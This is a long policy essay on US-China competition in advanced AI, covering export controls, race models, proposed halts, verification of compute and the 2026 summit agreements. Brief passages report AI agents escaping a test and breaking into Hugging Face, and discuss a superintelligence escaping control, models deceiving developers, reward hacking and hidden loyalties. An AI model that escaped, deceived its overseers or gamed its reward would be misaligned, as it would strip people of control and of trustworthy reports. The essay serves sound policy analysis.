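Many of the molecules in living things have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. Scientists can make mirror-image versions of some of them, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several at Chinese institutions, warned in the journal Science against building whole bacteria from such mirror-image molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, and few predators could eat them, so they might spread through people, animals and plants. The group recommended that nobody create them and that funders not support attempts to do so.

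Some of the scientists had wanted to make mirror cells themselves but gave up the work. China matters here because Ting Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou is one of the leaders in mirror-image biology. In 2022 it made a large mirror-image enzyme that can produce mirror-image RNA, one of the many parts a mirror cell would need. Researchers could continue to study individual molecules while stopping well short of making a living cell.

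Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that the danger of an invention can depend on the order in which others arrive. Missiles, for example, are less dangerous to a country that already has a shield against them. But he adds that some inventions might be almost impossible to defend against in any order, so suppressing the research would be the only protection. Mirror bacteria may be one of these. Encouragingly, scientists warned about them at least a decade before anyone was likely to succeed in making them. This is still a weak test of restraint, since nobody can make them yet and no country has an obvious reason to.

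### When restraint holds

The cases differ most in what a cheat could gain, whether people have another way to get what they want, and how easily outsiders would notice. Advanced AI looks worse than most of the others on the first of these:

| Technology | What a cheat could gain | Alternative | Can outsiders detect cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Little for about 20 years | Other fertility treatments | Usually only if someone talks |
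| Biological weapons | Some military advantage | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely |
| CFCs | Small profits | Other chemicals | Yes, by measuring the air |
| Mirror bacteria | Nothing obvious | Individual mirror molecules | Probably not |
| Advanced AI | Possibly a decisive advantage | Narrower AI tools, for some uses | Partly, because large data centres are hard to hide |

None of these examples shows every country giving up a technology that offered a quick and overwhelming advantage, which supports the narrow claim that Barnett and colleagues make. But people did change when these technologies arrived, how widely they spread or what form they took, often for decades. For the long-run future, a ten-year delay could be enough if people used it to build defences, solve misalignment or agree on who gets what before anyone can take it.

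China's record is better than its reputation in some respects. It has mostly kept to limits that required little sacrifice or that others helped to pay for. A scientist was responsible for the known breach in gene editing and factory owners for the one in CFCs, and no one has shown that either resulted from a decision in Beijing. Anyone checking a future agreement would therefore need to watch Chinese companies and provinces as well as the central government. The record is much weaker evidence of whether Beijing would keep a promise that put the party's survival at risk.

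Military programmes may be the hardest to restrain in any country. Buterin thinks a military is the most likely actor to create a disastrous superintelligence, and he expects governments to exempt their militaries from safety rules. The Soviet weapons programme shows how large such an exemption can become.

If superintelligence is feasible, there is perhaps a 5% chance that governments could permanently prevent everyone from building it without a hegemon to enforce the ban. If the United States and China both made a serious effort, there might be a 65% chance that they could delay it by at least several years. A country acting alone could more easily speed up the development of a vaccine, a secure operating system or a method of verification than stop its rival's AI, and it could start without anyone's agreement.

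## Would a lasting American lead offset Chinese influence?

The United States probably can't stop China from building advanced AI, but it might be able to keep China further behind. Anthropic makes the fullest case for trying in its May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12–24 months in the most capable AI, compared with about three to eight months in recent estimates.

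Anthropic's plan would deny China compute by catching smugglers, blocking Chinese access to foreign data centres and tightening limits on chipmaking equipment. It would stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which Anthropic says they do through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It would also promote American AI abroad so that other countries don't depend on Chinese systems. If this works, China won't match the AI that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies can use that time to set the rules. If Washington doesn't act, Anthropic expects Chinese models to stay only a few months behind, while Beijing puts them to use faster and sells cheap versions to much of the world.

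Anthropic would profit from every part of this plan. Chinese models compete with its own at lower prices, distillation lets others copy its products, and it would welcome government help with exports. Its claims could still be right, and there is other evidence on several of them.

### How a compute lead is supposed to grow

A company with more chips can run more experiments and more AI systems that do research, which helps it find ways to get better AI out of the same chips. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms, and then to a durable lead.

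Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay, roughly estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. The essay cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China, for a lead of about 18 months to three years. Smuggling at its usual rate would reduce the ratio to 10 and the lead to one to two years. If the United States also sold China its better chips, the ratio would fall to about 2 and the lead to four to seven months. Smuggling would therefore shorten the lead by 6–12 months, and chip sales would shorten it by another 8–17.

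The rule does not fit the present gap well. American companies already own roughly ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should put them one to two years ahead. Anthropic says Chinese companies make up the difference with smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If so, closing these routes would widen the gap. But Chinese companies also learn from published research and from seeing which approaches succeed, and export controls can't stop that. According to Astral Codex Ten, most advances in one country soon reach the other, which would also limit how much a compute lead can compound. Both explanations are probably partly right, so a 12-month lead looks achievable and a 24-month lead much less likely.

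### Export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but until recently Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this limit have until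 mid-February to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

The rule may not survive in court. The Commerce Department used to advise companies that export law did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

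While closing this route, Washington was also trying to sell China some chips directly. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is now two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing, a 25% tariff and a cap on sales to China of half the number sold to American customers. The Commerce Department approved ten Chinese buyers.

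Beijing then kept most of the chips out. In August it let in the first few, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter.

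An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. A government racing for superintelligence would be unlikely to leave them there. Beijing seems to care more about building its own chip industry, which fits the other evidence that it isn't racing.

American enforcement has been patchy. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the Commerce Department approved a buyer called New Matrix, and that New York Times reporters found an empty building at its listed address.

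American policy has also changed direction twice in a year, from refusing H200 sales to licensing them and then to the November rule. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December note on American technology controls, Rhodium Group expects Washington to settle somewhere between making deals with China and strict enforcement. To protect a lead into the mid-2030s, controls would have to survive at least two more presidential elections.

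### Have the controls worked?

The best evidence that export controls slow China down comes from people with reasons to deny it. Executives at top Chinese AI companies have blamed the controls for their shortage of compute, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the party-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese industry expert who thinks the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for quite some time.

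The same article predicts that losing the H200 will speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls. It was, but Chinese AI companies still mostly bought from Nvidia while they could. Washington cut them off, which brought Huawei customers that subsidies alone had not. The controls probably make Chinese AI weaker for some years and Chinese chipmaking stronger after that. Whether that is worth it depends on when the most important AI arrives.

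### Ding's objections

Timing is also central to Jeffrey Ding's criticism of the paper. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven assumptions that Ding considers unfounded, starting with the claim that the next two years will decide the contest. In January 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding jokes that such AI is always two years away. The forecast has moved back about as fast as time has passed, though the original window has another year to run.

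Ding argues that the drawbacks of export controls start to outweigh the benefits if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power. China would then have time to build a chip industry that no foreign government could cut off. This is his most important objection for the long-run future, because a lead in 2028 would achieve little if governments don't divide up space or entrench their rule until 2045.

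Ding also doubts Anthropic's claim that armies can put new AI to use in weeks. Electricity took decades to change warfare, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and Ding thinks a whole army or economy would need far longer to adapt. One reader replied that Ding hardly considers what happens if AI starts to improve itself. This reply is strong for software, because better AI could clean up its own work, but weaker for armies, which also have to buy equipment and retrain people.

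Ding doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America, because new technologies tend to spread slowly through its economy. If he is right, a small gap is less dangerous than Anthropic thinks. He partly accepts that the party would get early access to a Chinese model that was good at hacking, because companies may have to report software flaws to the government, but he notes that the rules are vague and that such models also help defenders. His main reply on distillation is that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books, is poorly placed to complain. This doesn't show that Chinese companies could manage without distillation.

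Anthropic's last claim is that a large American lead would make everyone safer, because a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly. Ding doubts this and cites a mathematical model of AI races with more complicated results.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

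A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and that would also be its expected score. If it lets the leader win, its expected score is s(1 − e). These scores are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose (up to the maximum of 1) without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

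This supports Anthropic's claim that a bigger lead allows more caution. But it also means that halving enmity improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead, so controls that doubled both the lead and the enmity would not improve safety. The November rule has probably increased enmity somewhat, since China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

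Each top American AI company's nearest rival is another American company, so extending the lead over China from six months to 18 would not by itself make those companies compete with each other more carefully. It would help mainly if they fear China much more than each other, or if Washington used the extra time to regulate them all.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Teams are less careful when there are more of them because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, and each is less likely to win.

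An exception occurs when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Excluding China from the race could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how much a team can gain by cutting corners.

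The model leaves out a lot, including sabotage between teams, agreements to stop, and any change in enmity in response to what the teams do. It is better for showing that a lead has no fixed effect on safety than for predicting the size of that effect.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more directly against racing. They start from two beliefs that supporters of a race need to hold. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either belief, but argue that if both are true, a race is likely to destroy what it is supposed to protect.

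The most immediate danger is war. If China believes that an American superintelligence could disarm it, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Good security doesn't solve this, because if China can't steal the research, it has to choose between accepting defeat and using force. If Chinese spies can steal it, China keeps up and America gains little from racing.

A second danger is losing control of the AI. To beat every army and every other AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave developers little time to find and correct misalignment. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped control.

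Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could end American democracy, because the owners would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over China. A race increases this risk because people working fast and in secret give courts, Congress and the public less opportunity to oversee them.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think both countries would rather hold back, provided each trusts the other to do the same. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. But the result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score were 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and if the score were above 10, the country would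 always race. Someone who trusts America to control a superintelligence and govern well with it will give racing alone a high score.

Katzke and Futerman argue only against racing to superintelligence, and accept that America could keep a general lead in technology without doing so. A lead might also arise without a race, because American companies are building more powerful AI for profit while Beijing is probably not trying to beat them to superintelligence. War would then be less likely, at least until Beijing changed its mind, but the risks of misalignment and of a takeover at home would remain.

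### Would China attack first?

Countries have sometimes gone to war because they expected to be weaker later. In 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted to fight soon because he thought Russia would be too strong within two or three years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers whether one country's lead in AI could drive a rival to war for the same reason.

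They give several reasons for doubt. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, hacking might not stop an American project for long, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But governments have taken such risks before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. An attack would be more likely if China could see that American AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war more easily if both sides thought they were in a race.

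If America were visibly a year or two ahead and close to superintelligence, there might be a 5% chance that China would use military force to stop it, and perhaps a 40% chance of serious sabotage, most likely by hacking. Sabotage would be less dangerous than war, but it could shorten the lead and provoke retaliation.

### What would the winner do next?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks what would happen if the United States gained its lead and nobody attacked. China would see that AGI was possible and start racing to build its own, perhaps within a year. The United States could hack or bomb Chinese projects, share its technology, or simply enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Branwen doubts that supporters of a race have chosen any of these options, and does not accept "ask the AGI" as a plan.

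The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Only the United States had it from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but no president was willing to.

Doing nothing could still reduce China's lasting influence if AI made economies grow fast enough. If every other economy doubled during a one-year lead while China's stood still, China's share of world output would fall by roughly half from 17%. If the others grew by only 10%, its share would fall to about 16%. A lead that ended before growth accelerated would have almost no effect on China's share.

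**Bargaining** would let America turn a temporary lead into a permanent agreement. China would have to accept a smaller share of the future because it would be less likely to win a contest. But that share would be secure, and the deal might also guarantee the party's survival. Anthropic also expects talks on AI safety to go best when America is well ahead. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will make Beijing less willing to cooperate, especially if future agreements rely on checks built into the chips.

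**Extra time for safety** is the use of a lead that longtermists should find most attractive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that America could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to work on alignment. Current safety rules slow development far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would shrink a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. By the essay's own conversion, that is a delay of less than a week. A serious pause might take a year, and would shorten America's lead over China by the same amount. If America used its whole lead this way, misalignment would be less likely, but China would have about as much influence as if there had been no lead. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Trump administration would choose to pause, given how little interest it has shown in alignment.

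Coercion could reduce Chinese influence the most. An American government with superintelligence might disable China's AI projects, force Beijing to accept limits on them, or try to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. China's nuclear weapons make any of these dangerous. The attempt could also give a small group in Washington power that no one could later take back.

Spreading American AI abroad might be the safest way to limit Chinese influence, and it would not require superintelligence. But Anthropic's plan undermines its own goal here, because the United States now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia and Brazil, which both helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. American companies can still build data centres there, but local companies that want their own may turn to Huawei.

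### Is a lead worth the risk?

As a rough estimate, China might keep about 20% of the future if the great powers reached superintelligence together, and about 7.5% after a peaceful American lead of a year or two. If party rule has a 10% chance of lasting for centuries, the lead would reduce the expected share of the future under lasting party rule from 2% to 0.75%. Even if a future under such rule were worth nothing, a 1.25 percentage point increase in the risk of AI takeover would cancel the gain.

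A lead would also make Chinese domination less likely. If it cut that chance from 4% to 1%, the benefit would grow by up to three percentage points. But a lead would make American domination more likely. If it raised that chance by ten points, and there is a 25% chance that American democracy will have failed by then, it would add 2.5 points to the chance of domination by an American dictator or company. These numbers are guesses, but with any similar numbers, the case for a lead depends more on what happens to American democracy than on how far behind China is.

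## What could an international agreement on advanced AI do, and what has been agreed?

The United States could agree with China on how both countries develop AI, instead of trying to outrun it. Proposals range from an emergency hotline to a treaty that AI systems would enforce. The stronger ones could change when superintelligence arrives and who controls it, but each country would need to check what the other was doing, and some of the tools for that don't exist yet. So far the two countries have agreed to little more than the hotline.

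### Hotlines and shared testing

A hotline lets a government explain an accident before another government mistakes it for an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. If American agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might retaliate. American officials could use the hotline to explain what had happened and help stop it.

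This works only if the Americans have noticed the escape and the Chinese believe them. A government could blame a runaway AI for its own deliberate attack. The other side also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Governments could also share methods for testing AI before its release without showing each other their models. They would all gain from better ways of detecting an AI that deceives its developers. Tests of hacking or weapons skills are harder to share, because a good set of hacking problems can also be used to train an AI to hack better.

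In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the official dialogue with China to write guidelines for periods of very rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

### Limits on capability

A more ambitious agreement would bar developers from building models above a set level of ability until they can show that their safeguards are good enough. The hard part is choosing what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it did not see in training. A lower score means better predictions.

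OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured mainly on its own private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is his main reason for a limit of this kind, because developers can see that a model is nearing a given score even when they can't predict what it will be able to do at that score.

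On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would raise the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and would base the first one on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

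Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thinks this one has serious drawbacks as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports one of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a better, lower log-perplexity of 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

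The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are also close on this measure, although they were released almost three years apart. If the companies had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly beyond GPT-4, they could have kept to the agreement and still made most of the next three years' progress.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure, and fears that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to maximise its reward instead of doing what people want. He prefers a mixture of measures: tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. This mixture would probably catch more than a single number would, but two rival governments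 could argue about every part of it. A single number is easier to put in a treaty, and perplexity may still be useful as one trigger among several.

Neither company has proposed a treaty, though Anthropic's chief executive comes closer to one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. In November he followed this with principles for legislation that, according to Diario TI, would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. But he also insists that no slowdown should let China overtake, and supports tighter chip controls to prevent it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s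 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing would therefore be joining a system that its rivals had designed partly to keep it behind.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft agreement for a full halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think AI companies are not on track to solve misalignment before they build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. People could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

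The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers could train models with fewer than 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, well above the limit. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

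Limits on computing would not be enough for long, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. A single breakthrough could shorten that time considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

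The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check legal training runs for unfamiliar methods.

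Restricting research on algorithms is the weakest part of the plan. A new algorithm can start as a few pages of notes, and American courts are reluctant to let the government suppress ideas. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and gave up after other publications released similar information. Beijing could silence its researchers more easily, but foreigners would find it hard to tell whether it had stopped their work or made it secret.

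The halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would offer other governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused to join would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions. If one still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the project. The draft does not specify how, but against a determined state the means might include sabotage or force.

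Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They think a race would be worse in all the most important ways, including the concentration of power. Whether one agrees depends on how likely one thinks misalignment is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might reasonably prefer a weaker agreement, while at 10% or more a halt is much easier to defend.

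### What inspectors could check

Advanced chips are the easiest thing to count, because few factories make them and training a leading model takes thousands. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would start in Taiwan for Nvidia's chips. Tracking Huawei's would require access to Chinese foundries, which Beijing regards as some of its most sensitive sites.

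Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues propose searching for hidden chips using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and spies.

We can roughly estimate how many missing chips would matter by assuming that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, and needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

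| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 1 month |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes, and satellites can see its power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips uses about as much as a large factory and would be much easier to disguise. Epoch's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than 50 times that. According to ITHome, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A secret project with 10,000 chips and equally good algorithms could therefore match that scale within a year.

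The table also shows that there would be little warning if a government openly broke the agreement. It could expel the inspectors, seize 100,000 chips in a monitored data centre and reach 10²⁶ operations in a month. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their chips and chip factories, which might extend that time to ten years or more, but chose to let people keep using the AI they already have.

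Besides counting chips, inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was using them to train a new model or run an old one. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because much of the training consists of generating answers, as in ordinary use. Scher and colleagues propose starting with continuous physical access for inspectors and having the coalition develop tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips. Methods for verifying remotely what a chip is running are at an early stage, and an owner who has hidden a chip can decline to install them.

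Finished models and algorithms are nearly impossible to count. A finished model fits on a few portable drives, so no inspector could be sure of having found every copy, and people can memorize algorithms and take them elsewhere.

If both governments wanted to, they could probably verify compliance with a limit on very large data centres within a year or two, using satellites, electricity records and resident inspectors. They could not yet be confident of finding a project with 10,000 chips, and may never be confident of finding secret research on algorithms. Verification is therefore good enough for an agreement that can tolerate some cheating, but not for one in which a single hidden success would be decisive.

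### A joint project

The two countries could also build advanced AI together. A joint project would pool chips in shared data centres and employ researchers from both countries, and everyone else would have to stay below an agreed limit. This would make verification easier in one respect, because any large training run outside the project would be illegal whatever its purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest that a carefully monitored global project might be one condition for ending the halt they propose.

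The partners would have to decide who could use the results. They could encrypt the finished model so that it ran only with keys from both governments, which would stop either from using it alone against the other. But researchers would go home with what they had learned, and a country that left the project could build its own version much more easily. A successful project would also have more power than any government, so whoever controlled its board might become a hegemon.

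The United States and China share one large scientific project, the ITER fusion reactor in France, but nobody expects it to give either country a decisive military advantage. A closer precedent is the failed American proposal of 1946 for an international authority to own the world's dangerous atomic facilities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. America's lead in AI would raise the same problem of whether the leading country should give up its advantage before or after controls are working.

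### Treaties that AI enforces

Ordinary treaties last as long as the parties fear the consequences of leaving. If China became much weaker or much stronger after signing one, the terms might not survive. An AI could remove this problem by enforcing the treaty, as William MacAskill imagines one enforcing a constitution.

The two governments would write the terms and train a system to interpret them. Engineers from both sides would inspect its code and training data and test it on thousands of imaginary disputes. The governments would then give it control over something both countries need. In a mild version, it could control the regular signatures that AI chips would need to keep working under Vitalik Buterin's proposal, so a country caught cheating would lose its computing power. In a strong version, every military robot would obey the system when the treaty was at stake. Both countries would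 store copies of the system, and neither could change it alone.

Nobody can build this safely now. Each government would have to be sure that the AI was not misaligned and that the other government had not given it a secret loyalty. A mistake in the terms could last as long as the system did. Since the agreement requires very capable and reliable AI, it can't control how countries first develop such AI.

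A more modest use of AI, inspecting companies, may come sooner. Both countries could put an AI inspector on a sealed computer, let it read a company's code and records, allow it to report only whether the company had broken the rules, and then erase it. The company could then prove it had followed the rules without giving its secrets to a foreign government. The inspector would need to be reliable, but a failure would do less damage because it could not enforce anything.

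### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They reached their main agreement on AI in September. According to the White House, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

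The White House also announced that both leaders would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's account of the summit kept the usual term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue does not show that either government has a policy on superintelligence in the stricter sense.

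It was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Those could include an escaped agent that attacks a power grid, but perhaps not a model that deceives its developers inside a laboratory, even though the deception might be the more important warning.

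In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that they should have no illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods would go beyond the exchange of views that the White House had described.

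Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed a narrower commitment, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put that one in writing.

"Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer switches on a thousand drones and lets them choose. VOA quoted Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people. Neither country could check the other's practice from outside. The understanding might still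 make a general hesitate, and diplomats could define it more precisely later.

These steps could all make an accidental conflict less likely, but none of them delays an AI system, limits what it can do, changes who builds it or lets one country inspect another's laboratories. They do not steer the technology, except perhaps in a few military uses.

### Two governments that won't slow down

Trump has openly rejected a slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September, Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that might control or stifle the technology, though he said its bad elements needed watching. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

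Beijing sounds more willing but has not offered to slow down either. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi used the Shenzhen summit to urge the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. But Chinese state media have been hostile to pacing. Alberto quotes Global Times making much the same accusation against Amodei's proposal as China Daily did. These newspapers do not negotiate treaties, and they were attacking an American company's plan, so Beijing might respond differently to an offer from the US government that also restrained American companies. Washington has not made such an offer.

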